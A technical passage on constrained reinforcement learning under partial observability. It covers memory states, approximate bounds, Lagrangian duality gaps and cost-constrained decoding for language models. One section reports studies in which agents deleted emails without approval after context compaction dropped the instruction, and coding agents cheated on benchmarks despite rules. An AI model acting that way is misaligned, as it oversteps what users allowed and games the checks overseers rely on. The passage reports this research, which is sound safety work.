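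| Limit on expected cost | Best reward with the full history | Best reward with the merged vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With the full history and a limit of 0.1, the robot always enters after a clear reading and enters one time in five after a warning. With the merged vector, it enters one time in five after either reading, because it cannot enter less often after a warning without also entering less often after a clear reading. No multiplier fixes this, since the penalty for entering at the merged vector is the same after both histories.

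A policy that uses the merged vector can still meet the limit by rarely entering the corridor, but the robot can no longer be more careful in the episodes when people are there. Training the network to predict observations as well would help only if some later reading depended on whether people were in the corridor.

Subramanian and colleagues give a general version of the same structure, without a constraint. The state has two parts that evolve independently given the action, and the reward depends only on the first. The first part is therefore an information state, and a memory that ignores the second part is sufficient for maximising reward. If the cost depends on the second part, that memory omits the information that the constraint depends on.

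### Separate tolerances for reward and cost

A trained network will rarely meet the conditions exactly. An approximate information state meets them up to a stated error. In the unconstrained version that Sinha and Mahajan present, ε bounds the error in predicted reward and δ bounds the distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next memory value. The resulting policy then falls short of the best history-dependent one by at most

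2 [ε + γδρ] / (1 − γ)

where ρ measures how much the predicted value varies with the memory content. A related bound, half as large, covers the error in predicting the value of a given policy. Its proof works equally well for cost. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and both errors are at most 0.01, with δ measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. The predicted cost return can then be wrong by up to (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 10)/0.1 = 1, which is more than the grid robot's entire limit of 0.692. Both errors would have to fall to 0.001 to bring the bound down to 0.1.

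*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* extends the idea to constrained problems for teams of agents, with a single agent as a special case. Its definition sets separate tolerances for reward (ε₁), cost (ε₂) and observations (δ), and requires prediction errors of at most ε₁/4, ε₂/4 and δ/8, respectively. In the corridor with the fork, the merged vector predicts reward exactly but predicts a cost of 0.5 where the true cost is 0 or 1, so it passes the test for reward and fails any strict test for cost.

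The definition does not include the multiplier λ. A memory that predicts reward and cost separately remains valid for every λ, but a simpler one that predicts only the combined score r − λc may not. At λ = 1, an action with reward 1 and cost 1 has the same score as an action with reward 0 and cost 0, so the simpler memory may merge the histories behind them. Once training lowers λ to 0.5, the scores differ by 0.5 and the memory is wrong. The network would have to learn a new compression every time λ changed.

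The multiplier does enter the resulting bound. For one agent with one constraint and no private information, the loss in the Lagrangian is at most

[ε₁ + λε₂ + γδN] / (1 − γ), with N = (r_max + λc_max) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and c_max are the largest absolute reward and cost in a single step. A high price on cost magnifies every error in predicting cost. The Slater condition caps the optimal multiplier, and so limits this effect.

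The bound does not cap the cost itself. A policy can come close to the best Lagrangian value and still exceed the limit, as in the two-action problem. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* acknowledges that the policy its planning method computes may violate the constraints, and relies on continued updates of λ to correct this during learning.

The paper proposes training such a memory as a recurrent network with a second network attached that predicts reward, each cost and the next observation. The prediction errors are used to train the memory, and the second network is needed only during training. The paper reports no experiments. Sinha and Mahajan describe tests of a similar design without constraints, where adding a prediction loss clearly improved recurrent agents on the larger tasks of MiniGrid, a set of simulated navigation problems. Neither design certifies a particular ε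 or δ, because the definitions require small errors after every history, whereas training reduces the average error over sampled histories.

### What the memory needs as input

The update rule for z includes the agent's last action. Without it, z can lose information that no later reading restores. For example, a robot might turn left or right at random and see an identical wall either way. If its network receives only sensor readings, z is the same in both places, even if one of them is dangerous.

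An agent with a deterministic policy could avoid this problem, because its previous vector already determines which action it took. But constrained problems generally call for randomised policies, under which the vector does not determine the action. The network therefore needs the action the agent drew, not just the action probabilities.

Costs raise a similar issue. Sinha and Mahajan point out that work on learning under partial observability implicitly counts rewards among the observations. Otherwise, the memory update needs rewards as an extra input. For the grid robot, a cost of 1 proves that its cell is unsafe, even when the sensor reads "safe". If the policy may use costs, the history must include them and the belief must account for them. A robot that learned to rely on costs will also need them after deployment, when there may be no instrument to measure them.

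## Text prefixes as states in language models

A language model answering a single prompt reads its whole history before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), so its designers do not have to decide which parts of that history to keep in memory, as a robot's designers do. The history, called the prefix, consists of the prompt and the tokens generated so far. With the prefix as the state, the constrained problem has a closed-form solution, but the exact solution is hard to compute token by token. The prefix also stops being a sufficient state when the model loses part of its text or depends on things outside that text.

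### One token at a time

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation as a Markov decision process. For a prompt x and response tokens y_0, y_1, …, the state at step t is

s_t = (x, y_0, …, y_{t−1})

The action a_t is the next token, and the transition appends it to the state. A special end token finishes the episode. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the completed response y receives its score r(x, y).

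*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) adds costs and limits to the same process. It discounts future costs, which is questionable for long answers. At γ = 0.99, harm at the 500th token would count for less than 1% of its undiscounted cost. The rest of this section uses no discounting.

The Markov property holds by construction because the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. The latest token alone would not be enough to serve as a state. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the latest token is "brown", which gives too little information about the sentence.

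If the cost depends only on the prompt and the response, nothing relevant is hidden, so the agent does not need a belief about hidden state. The choice of constraint is also simpler. The expected cost of a complete response equals its actual cost, so limiting expected cost at every history also limits the actual cost of every response.

But the Markov property does not make learning easier. Like the robot's histories, prefixes form a tree, and each occurs at most once per episode. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has 125 trillion possible three-token continuations. Two wordings of the same dangerous request are unrelated states, so any generalisation from one to the other comes from the neural network, and CMDP theory does not guarantee it.

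Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, analyse what this costs in deterministic tasks without a constraint. For a task of H steps, they bound the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy found during training by

H ε_opt + H √( max E[(d*/d)²] ) ε_stat

where ε_opt is the optimisation error and ε_stat is the error in estimated advantages. The ratio d*/d compares how often the optimal policy and the current policy produce the same action history. If one sequence of 20 binary choices is correct and the current policy chooses at random, the square root is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Using a compact state instead of the history replaces this with a ratio of state frequencies, which can be far smaller. If a learned model supplies the state, its error rate ε_P adds 2H³ε_P to the bound.

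Yuan and Xie also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles. The model solved 2.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 0.1% of Futoshiki puzzles when given only the starting position and its own earlier moves. It solved 76.1% and 75.0% when given the current board, and 57.4% and 44.4% when given the current board along with the full record of earlier boards and moves. Providing the current board would probably help less for models that reason in text, because they can work out the board themselves. Yuan and Xie prevented this by allowing the model to output only its next move.

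Cost estimates suffer from the same difficulty, because an update can make common the prefixes that training had rarely reached.

### From tokens to whole responses

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response:

π(y | x) = Π π(y_t | s_t)

Conversely, any distribution over responses determines the probability of each next token. The response can therefore count as a single action chosen after reading the prompt, a formulation that *CPGD* (2025) calls a response-level Markov decision process. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x, the expected cost is

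V_c(π) = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y π(y | x) c(x, y)

and the expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in the response probabilities. If an operator draws 30% of responses from one policy and 70% from another, the expected reward and cost are 30/70 averages of those of the two policies. A single token-level policy can reproduce this mixture. The limit on expected cost is a linear inequality, so the permitted response distributions form a convex set. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce such a mixture.

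### The constrained solution in closed form

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is typically the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. The constrained problem is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

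For a fixed multiplier λ, each response has a net reward of r − λc. Define a tilted policy that reweights the reference model by net reward:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r − λc)/β) / Z_λ(x)

Here Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ(x)

Substituting this into the Lagrangian shows that, for each prompt, any policy π has the value

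β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

plus the constant λd. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states this result for a general score.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often. The safe response has reward 0 and cost 0. The risky one has reward 2 and cost 1. With β = 1 and no constraint, the odds of the risky response are e² to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. A limit of 0.2 on expected cost requires odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4:

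exp(2 − λ) = 1/4, so λ = 2 + ln 4 ≈ 3.39

The expected reward falls from 1.76 to 0.4. The correct multiplier fully determines the policy here, unlike in the two-action problem without a KL penalty.

A small β weakens this advantage. For general β, the correct multiplier is 2 + β ln 4. If the multiplier is 0.1 too low, the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 0.22 at β = 1, but to 0.40 at β = 0.1.

The limit still applies only to the average over prompts. On another prompt, the reference model might give the same risky response with probability 0.9. The tilted policy would still give it 69% of the time with λ = 3.39 and β = 1.

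### Calibrating the multiplier without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the closed form to control a language model without changing its weights. Their method, LARA, finds λ by minimising the dual function

g(λ) = β E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λd

The slope of g at λ is d minus the expected cost of π_λ. Raising λ never raises that cost, so a binary search can find the λ at which the cost equals the limit d. LARA estimates g from a small set of prompts and several reference-model responses to each, then passes r − λc to an existing decoding method as the score to maximise.

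According to Chittepu and colleagues, the multiplier has an exact interpretation when a method scores complete responses, because the constrained solution is a distribution over complete responses. When a method scores partial responses to choose the next token, the multiplier is only a heuristic, and the expected cost may not equal the limit.

Even in the first case, exactness depends on how the method selects a response. The main sequence-level method in their experiments is best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In the two-response example, λ = 3.39 gives the risky response a net reward of −1.39, so best-of-N returns it only if all N samples are risky. The expected cost is 0.25 for N = 2, which exceeds the limit, and 0.125 for N = 3, which is lower than the limit requires. Rejection sampling would match π_λ exactly by accepting every safe sample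 and a quarter of the risky ones, and it would need 1.6 samples on average.

In the experiments, best-of-N behaved much as the theory predicts. For two 3-billion-parameter models on test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, multipliers below the calibrated value broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. However, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing λ barely changed best-of-N's scores. That judge's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models, so it may have been unable to separate the two qualities.

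Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The proof gives no usable sample size because its error bound contains the factor exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C bound the absolute reward and cost, and Λ is the largest λ searched. With R = 2, C = 1, Λ = 4 and β = 1, getting the bound's sampling term below 0.1 would take more than 10²² responses per prompt.

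### Why exact decoding must look ahead

To follow π_λ one token at a time, a decoder must know what each possible token is likely to lead to. Let

F_λ(s) = β log E_ref[ exp((r − λc)/β) | s ]

where the expectation covers every way in which the reference model might complete prefix s. This quantity is called the soft value. The probability of token a under π_λ is the reweighted probability of all completions that begin with s and a, divided by that of all completions that begin with s. This gives

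π_λ(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((F_λ(s, a) − F_λ(s))/β)

The rule therefore requires the future reward and cost of every prefix the decoder considers. Zhang's analysis shows that their plain expected values are not enough. Suppose a response has two equally likely openings. One always leads to a net reward of 1, and the other leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected net reward of 1, but at β = 1 the exact policy chooses the second opening 61% of the time, because it can still favour the better ending when choosing later tokens.

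Computing soft values exactly would require a sum over all completions. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) shows that a token-level policy equivalent to the standard whole-response solution is intractable. Practical decoders therefore use approximations, three of which Chittepu and colleagues compared:

- ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete responses to unfinished ones, which it was not trained to score.
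- PARGS trains a model on partial responses, but assumes that each partial response inherits the preference label of the complete one.
- CD-Q estimates the expected final score if the reference model completes the response, a value function defined in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023).

CD-Q performed best of the three. The specialised models scored all three as less helpful but less harmful than the original model.

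Under a constraint, plain expected values have a practical advantage over soft values. Separate predictions of reward and cost can be combined as V_r(s) − λV_c(s) for any λ, whereas soft values must be recomputed whenever λ changes.

Labels for complete responses do not determine how much each token contributed to the harm. Along any response, the differences F_λ(s, a) − F_λ(s) add up to the final net reward minus β log Z_λ(x), but there are many other ways to divide the same total among the tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) notes that inferring a particular division requires structure from data or prior knowledge. A token-level cost model therefore depends on assumptions that the response labels cannot confirm.

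### When the prefix is not enough

When a session exceeds the amount of text that a model can read at once, the software cuts off old tokens or replaces them with a summary, a step called compaction. Cutting off tokens does not by itself break the Markov property, because the visible text and the new token still determine the next visible text. But an action's cost may depend on the removed text. For example, if a user asked an agent not to delete emails without approval and that instruction has been removed, the visible text can be the same as in a session where deletion was allowed.

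In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. The agent never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions afterward. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with violations to 13, so loss of the text may not explain every violation. Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. A separate component that extracted instructions and appended them to the summary kept more than 90%.

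Good task performance can hide this loss. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, yet forcing earlier compaction on the same tasks had little effect on scores. The study did not find that lost rules caused the cheating, which began before the first compaction. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A memory trained only on reward can also lose constraints while task performance remains good.

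Even when a model can read the whole conversation, the text may not reveal what the user wants. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding model that could ask questions about incomplete instructions. One prompt broke off after asking for "the sum of squared". The full task, which the model could not see, required rounding each number up before squaring it. The prefix did not determine which program would pass the tests or how the simulated user would answer a question.

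As in any CPOMDP, the complete prefix can serve as the state for expected reward and cost, provided that users and tasks keep coming from the same distribution. But enforcing a cost limit at every history no longer guarantees a cost limit on every episode.

Tools and websites with hidden state have the same effect, and they also invalidate the closed form. Suppose the model's only possible action is to call a tool, which returns a safe result or a risky one with equal probability. If these results have the rewards and costs of the two responses above, the tilted formula assigns the risky result a probability of 0.2. The model cannot change the tool's behaviour, so the true probability stays at 0.5 and no policy can meet the limit. Zhang gives the correct equations for a final reward R. With net reward in place of R, they are

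Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where V(s) is the net reward at the end of the episode. The first equation takes a plain average over outcomes that the model does not control. The second applies the exponential weighting only to its own tokens.

Finally, the cost may depend on facts outside the text. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, give the example of a cost for statements that contradict a knowledge base. The sentence "The bridge is open" can have different costs on different days, even if the prefix is identical. Adding the relevant facts to the prefix solves the problem if they are available. A cost model that takes only the text as input avoids the problem formally, because the prefix fully determines its score, but any resulting guarantee covers the score,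 which can differ from the actual harm.

### Token-level and turn-level states

In a dialogue, an episode can contain many responses. A designer can treat each token as an action or each complete turn as one.

| | Token level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|
| State | Conversation and unfinished response | Conversation up to the model's turn |
| Action | Next token | Complete response |
| Transition | Appends the token; after the end of a turn, also adds the user's reply | Adds the response and the user's reply |
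| Steps in six turns of 200 tokens | 1,200 | 6 |

*ArCHer* (2024) shows how to construct a token-level process in which any policy has the same value as in the turn-level process. The same construction works for cost, so expected totals are the same at both levels. The discounting must match, however, because a factor of 0.99 per turn reduces later costs far less than the same factor per token.

The KL penalty is also the same at both levels, because the expected token-level divergences add up to the divergence between complete responses. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses a version of this identity to show that when several wordings lead to the same action, with the same reward and consequences, the optimal policy changes how often it takes the action but keeps the reference model's mix of wordings. The cost must also be the same for each wording. The result fails if the score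 depends on individual tokens or if discounting depends on length.

Turn-level states suit costs that arise once per response. Rajput and Vogelstein limited the average number of questions per episode, and counted individual questions instead of turns so that putting several questions into one message would not get around the limit. Treating each turn as one step also shortens episodes, which helps with guarantees that weaken as the number of steps grows, such as trust-region bounds on policy updates. However, each action then comes from an enormous set of possible responses, and a turn-level cost estimate cannot flag a harmful response partway through decoding.

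## Checking whether Lagrange multipliers lose anything

Primal–dual training replaces the cost limit with a penalty on cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. This leaves the best achievable value unchanged if the duality gap is zero, which depends on the set of policies the designer searches over. Under the same limit, the multiplier method may give the right value for policies that remember their whole history but double the right value for policies that react only to their latest observation.

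The duality gap can be read off a graph. For a given class of policies, let R*(x) be the highest expected reward among policies whose expected cost is at most x. For a multiplier λ, draw the lowest line of slope λ that never falls below the graph of R*. The height of this line at the cost limit, x = d, is the highest Lagrangian that the class attains, and the multiplier problem is to find the slope that minimizes this height. If the graph is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line between two of its points, some line touches it at d and there is no gap. If the graph does fall below such a line at d, every line drawn with a slope λ passes above the graph there, and the smallest vertical distance between them at d is the duality gap.

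### The linear program behind the standard theorem

Suppose the agent sees the state. Its expected reward is not linear in the action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state is a product of them. It is linear in the occupancy measure μ, however, so the constrained problem is a linear program with one unknown μ(s, a) for each state–action pair:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

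subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Σ_a μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

μ(s, a) ≥ 0

The program's flow constraints are the balance equations that every occupancy measure obeys at each state. For a grid robot that knows its cell, the program has 196 unknowns, 49 flow constraints and one cost limit.

Because the flow constraints are linear, the average of two occupancy measures that satisfy them also satisfies them, and some stationary policy produces that average. If two policies are the best for two different limits, the policy with their average occupancy measure has the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. R* is therefore a concave function of the limit. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference for this approach, and Paternain and colleagues use the approach to prove strong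 duality for bounded rewards when the Slater condition holds.

The Slater condition keeps the slope of the touching line finite. Suppose some policy π̃ has an expected cost that is ξ below the limit. With the optimal multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of π̃ is V_r(π̃) + λ*ξ, which cannot exceed R*(d). Hence

λ* ≤ (R*(d) − V_r(π̃)) / ξ

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the multiplier is at most 100. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises this bound to 1,000.

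If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier problem may have no finite value. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes the converse, that an unbounded multiplier problem proves the limit is impossible to meet. This holds for any class of policies. A multiplier that keeps rising during training is only a hint that no policy meets the limit, because the policy updates may be failing to find one that does.

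Even when the policy sees the state, the gap can be positive if the limit must hold under the worst of several transition models. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each model, and the worst model for reward may not be the worst for cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability lies between two bounds. The gap is positive in this example but becomes zero if the bounds coincide. If the designer instead has a probability distribution over the models and one model applies throughout each episode, the model is part of the hidden state, and the problem is an ordinary CPOMDP.

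### Policies that use the full history

Every history has only one predecessor, so its flow constraint is short. If h′ consists of h followed by action a and observation o, then

μ(h′) = γ μ(h, a) Pr(o | h, a)

These constraints are also linear, so the averaging argument still works. If episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many observations and actions, the linear program is finite and ordinary linear programming theory gives strong duality. With endless episodes, the program has infinitely many unknowns and can have a duality gap, so the proof needs an additional argument.

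Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, show that the duality gap is zero and that, if any policy meets the limit, some history-dependent policy is optimal. They assume a discount factor below 1, countably many observations, finitely many actions, bounded costs, and rewards that are bounded above. The hidden state can be continuous, but the theorem does not cover continuous actions, such as the torque of a robot's motor.

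In this theorem, the Slater condition is needed only to ensure that a finite multiplier attains the minimum. For example, suppose an agent first sees a number i = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2^(−i). It can then enter a corridor for a reward of 1 and a cost of 2^(−i), or stay out for no reward and no cost. With a cost limit of 0, it must always stay out, so the best permitted reward is 0. But for any finite λ, entering is worthwhile whenever 2^i exceeds λ, so the maximum of the Lagrangian is positive. This maximum approaches 0 only as λ grows without bound. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite multiplier attains the minimum, so training has no correct multiplier to find.

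The proof has five steps:

1. A policy is a list with one action distribution for each history. Since the list is countable and the actions are finite, any sequence of policies contains a subsequence that converges at every history. This property is called compactness.
2. The probability of any particular history is a product of finitely many action and observation probabilities, so it converges too. It follows that the Lagrangian of the limiting policy is at least as good as the values that the sequence approaches.
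3. The Lagrangian is not linear in the action probabilities. Khan and Subramanian therefore consider mixtures, which draw a complete policy at random before the episode starts. The Lagrangian is linear in the probabilities of the draw.
4. A version of Sion's minimax theorem then allows the maximum over mixtures and the minimum over multipliers to swap places, which closes the gap for mixtures.
5. A single history-dependent policy can reproduce any mixture. After history h it takes action a with probability Pr(h, a)/Pr(h), where both probabilities are those of the mixture.

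The last step relies on the agent remembering its own actions, because they are evidence about which policy the mixture would have drawn.

Khan and Subramanian avoided occupancy measures because they wanted a theorem for teams whose members have different information. The usual approach replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator who gives each member a rule for turning private observations into actions. Constraints make randomised rules necessary, so the coordinator chooses among uncountably many rules. The equivalent CMDP then has uncountably many states, while most theorems about occupancy measures assume countably many. A single agent with countably many observations does not have this problem. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) later defines occupancy measures directly on pairs of histories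 and actions.

### Memoryless policies can have a gap

Suppose an agent acts twice, seeing the same observation and picking 0 or 1 each time. The reward is 1 if both picks are 1 and 0 otherwise. The cost is the number of 1s picked, and the limit on expected cost is 1. There is no discounting.

A memoryless policy picks 1 with the same probability p both times, so its expected reward is p² and its expected cost is 2p. The limit requires p ≤ 1/2, and the best permitted reward is 1/4. The Lagrangian is

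p² − λ(2p − 1)

This curve bends upwards in p, so its maximum is at one of the ends. It equals λ at p = 0 and 1 − λ at p = 1. The larger of these two values is smallest at λ = 1/2, where both are 1/2. The multiplier problem therefore has value 1/2, twice the reward of the best permitted policy.

Training also favours the wrong policies. At λ = 1/2 the Lagrangian is (p − 1/2)² + 1/4, which is lowest at p = 1/2. Training maximises the Lagrangian, so the best permitted policy, p = 1/2, scores lower than every other memoryless policy. An algorithm that holds λ at its correct value and improves the policy will move away from p = 1/2, towards either never or always picking 1.

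An agent that knows the time step can still earn at most 1/4 within the limit. If it picks 1 with probability p at the first step and q at the second, its expected reward is pq and its expected cost is p + q. An agent that remembers its first pick can earn 1/2 at an expected cost of 1 by flipping a coin for that pick and then repeating it. No policy can do better within the limit, because the reward never exceeds half the cost.

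The version with a clock also describes two agents who each choose once, simultaneously and without communicating. The gap is the same, so Khan and Subramanian's 2023 theorem, stated for teams, is reliable only for a single agent. Its proof applies the minimax theorem to independent random draws by the team members, and such draws do not form a convex set. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that strong duality may fail when agents randomise independently.

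### The shape of the memoryless set

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe which occupancy measures memoryless policies can produce. The flow constraints still apply, but states that look the same to the agent must also have the same proportions of actions. If s₁ and s₂ always produce the same observation and the actions are 0 and 1, this means

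μ(s₁, 0) μ(s₂, 1) = μ(s₁, 1) μ(s₂, 0)

The condition is quadratic, so the average of two occupancy measures that satisfy it may not satisfy it. In the two-action example, let s₁ and s₂ be the hidden states after a first pick of 0 and 1, respectively. A policy that never picks 1 visits only s₁, and a policy that always picks 1 visits only s₂, so both sides of the equation are 0 for each policy. If both steps have equal weight, the average of their occupancy measures has μ(s₁, 0) = μ(s₂, 1) = 1/4 and μ(s₁, 1) = μ(s₂, 0) = 0. The left side is then 1/16 and the right side is 0. No memoryless policy produces this average, so the argument that ruled out a gap in the observable case fails.

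For sensors without noise, *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) gives the number of quadratic equations as (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1), where |S|, |O| and |A| are the numbers of states, observations and actions. The grid robot, with 49 cells, five labels and four actions, would have 132. If every state had its own label, there would be none, and the problem would again be a linear program. Noisy sensors can lead to polynomial conditions of higher degree.

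The same geometry applies to finite-memory policies, which are memoryless policies on an enlarged state. Window policies can therefore have a duality gap. Zaccaria and colleagues prove strong duality for a CMDP whose states are windows, but this CMDP only approximates the real process. Combining their bounds with strong duality for histories limits the gap for window policies in the real process to

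2δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ)), with δ = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

Here l is the window length and ξ is the Slater margin, which must exceed 2δ. The bound assumes filter stability, meaning here that each new action and observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fraction κ. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ξ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the gap is at most 0.26 for a 15-step window and 0.008 for a 20-step window.

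The duality gap measures only the reward lost by replacing the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, so it can be zero even when the agent's memory discards information it needs. In the corridor example where a memory trained on reward discards the sensor reading, the graph of R* is a straight line up to its maximum, so the gap is zero. Yet at a limit of 0.1, the robot earns only 0.2 instead of the 0.6 possible with the full history.

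Memoryless policies also make the multiplier problem harder to solve. For each value of λ, the designer must find the best memoryless policy for the combined reward. This is NP-hard in general, and a search may stop at a local optimum. A designer who knows the transition and observation probabilities could instead optimise the occupancy measure under the polynomial conditions, adding the cost limit as one more linear inequality. Müller and Montúfar tested this kind of optimisation, without a cost limit, on mazes with 7 to 199 states. The policies it found earned about as much reward as those from two other methods, and its running time grew more slowly with the size of the maze. Optimising the occupancy measure with the cost limit avoids the multiplier's gap, but the solver can still stop at a local optimum.

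### What approximation error means for a network

Neural networks represent only some of the policies that exist, so strong duality for all policies does not automatically apply to them. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss using the network's approximation error. They call a network ε-universal if, for every policy π, some setting θ of its weights satisfies

Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s

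The argument starts from the best policy under a slightly tighter limit. A network policy within ε of it has almost the same expected cost, and so meets the original limit. It also earns almost the same reward. If B bounds the absolute reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for the tighter limit, the total loss is at most

B(1 + λ_ε) ε / (1 − γ)²

The optimal value of the multiplier problem lies between the values of the best permitted network policy and the best permitted policy of any kind, so this expression also bounds the duality gap.

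The published theorem has 1 − γ in the denominator where it should have (1 − γ)², so its bound on the loss is too small. Paternain and colleagues correctly show that the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), but converting occupancy measures into total discounted reward requires dividing by 1 − γ again. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the constraint has no effect, and an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in one state. The ideal policy stays forever and earns 10. If the network must leave with probability at least 0.005 at every step, then ε is 0.01 and the best it can earn is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.995), or about 9.57. The loss is therefore about 0.43, which exceeds the published bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 1. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses the theorem with the published factor.

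The correction makes the requirement on the network much stricter. For B = 1 and λ_ε = 2, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires ε below about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and below about 0.000003 at γ = 0.99.

For a policy with memory, the definition has to hold after every history of every length. No window policy can satisfy it with a small ε. If two histories look the same within the window, the original policy may always pick 0 after one and always pick 1 after the other. The network must use the same action probabilities after both, so its error is at least 1 after one of them. With ε = 1, B = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is at least 100, although no policy can get a return of more than 10. A recurrent network whose vector has finite precision has the same problem, because infinitely many histories must share finitely many vectors.

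The proof requires less than the definition. The network only has to approximate one good policy, and its error matters only on average over the histories that this policy produces, weighted by their discounted frequency. This average can be small if old observations soon become irrelevant. According to *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026), guarantees for finite windows seem hopeless without such forgetting, because important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past. An operator cannot measure the average error directly without knowing the good policy, so for networks over histories, ε is usually an assumption.

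Paternain and colleagues add that common networks are often not universal even when they see the state, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution. This restriction applies to continuous actions. With finitely many actions, a network that outputs a separate probability for each can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, so the main remaining obstacle is memory.

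Paternain and colleagues illustrate the effect of merging states with an experiment. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They grouped neighbouring cells and made the agent use the same action probabilities throughout each group, much as if it could not tell the cells apart. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

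### Drawing one saved policy for each episode

Mixing policies removes the duality gap for any class of policies. If an operator draws policy π_i with probability w_i at the start of an episode and uses it until the end, the expected reward is Σ w_i V_r(π_i) and the expected cost is Σ w_i V_c(π_i). Mixing therefore raises R* wherever its graph falls below a line segment joining two of its points. It does not change the value of the multiplier problem, because an average of Lagrangians never exceeds the largest of them. The duality gap without mixing therefore equals the increase in optimal reward that mixing allows.

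In the two-action example, the operator can save the policy that always picks 0 and the policy that always picks 1, and draw each with probability 1/2. The expected reward is 1/2 and the expected cost is 1. Two policies are always enough for one limit, and K + 1 are enough for K limits.

The agent must use the policy it draws for the whole episode, so the draw acts as a memory and a mixture of memoryless policies is not memoryless. An agent with full recall can reproduce any mixture without the draw, so mixing helps only agents that lack full recall.

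The deployed system has to draw exactly once per episode, with the intended probabilities. If the software draws again before the second action, both picks are 1 only a quarter of the time, and the reward falls to 1/4 at the same expected cost. If a manufacturer makes one draw for each robot instead of one for each episode, half the robots will have a cost of 2 in every episode. Users must not be able to influence the draw, because someone who restarts a conversation until the more permissive policy appears changes the probabilities on which the limit depends. A team needs a shared random draw or some communication, because separate draws by its members recreate the gap.

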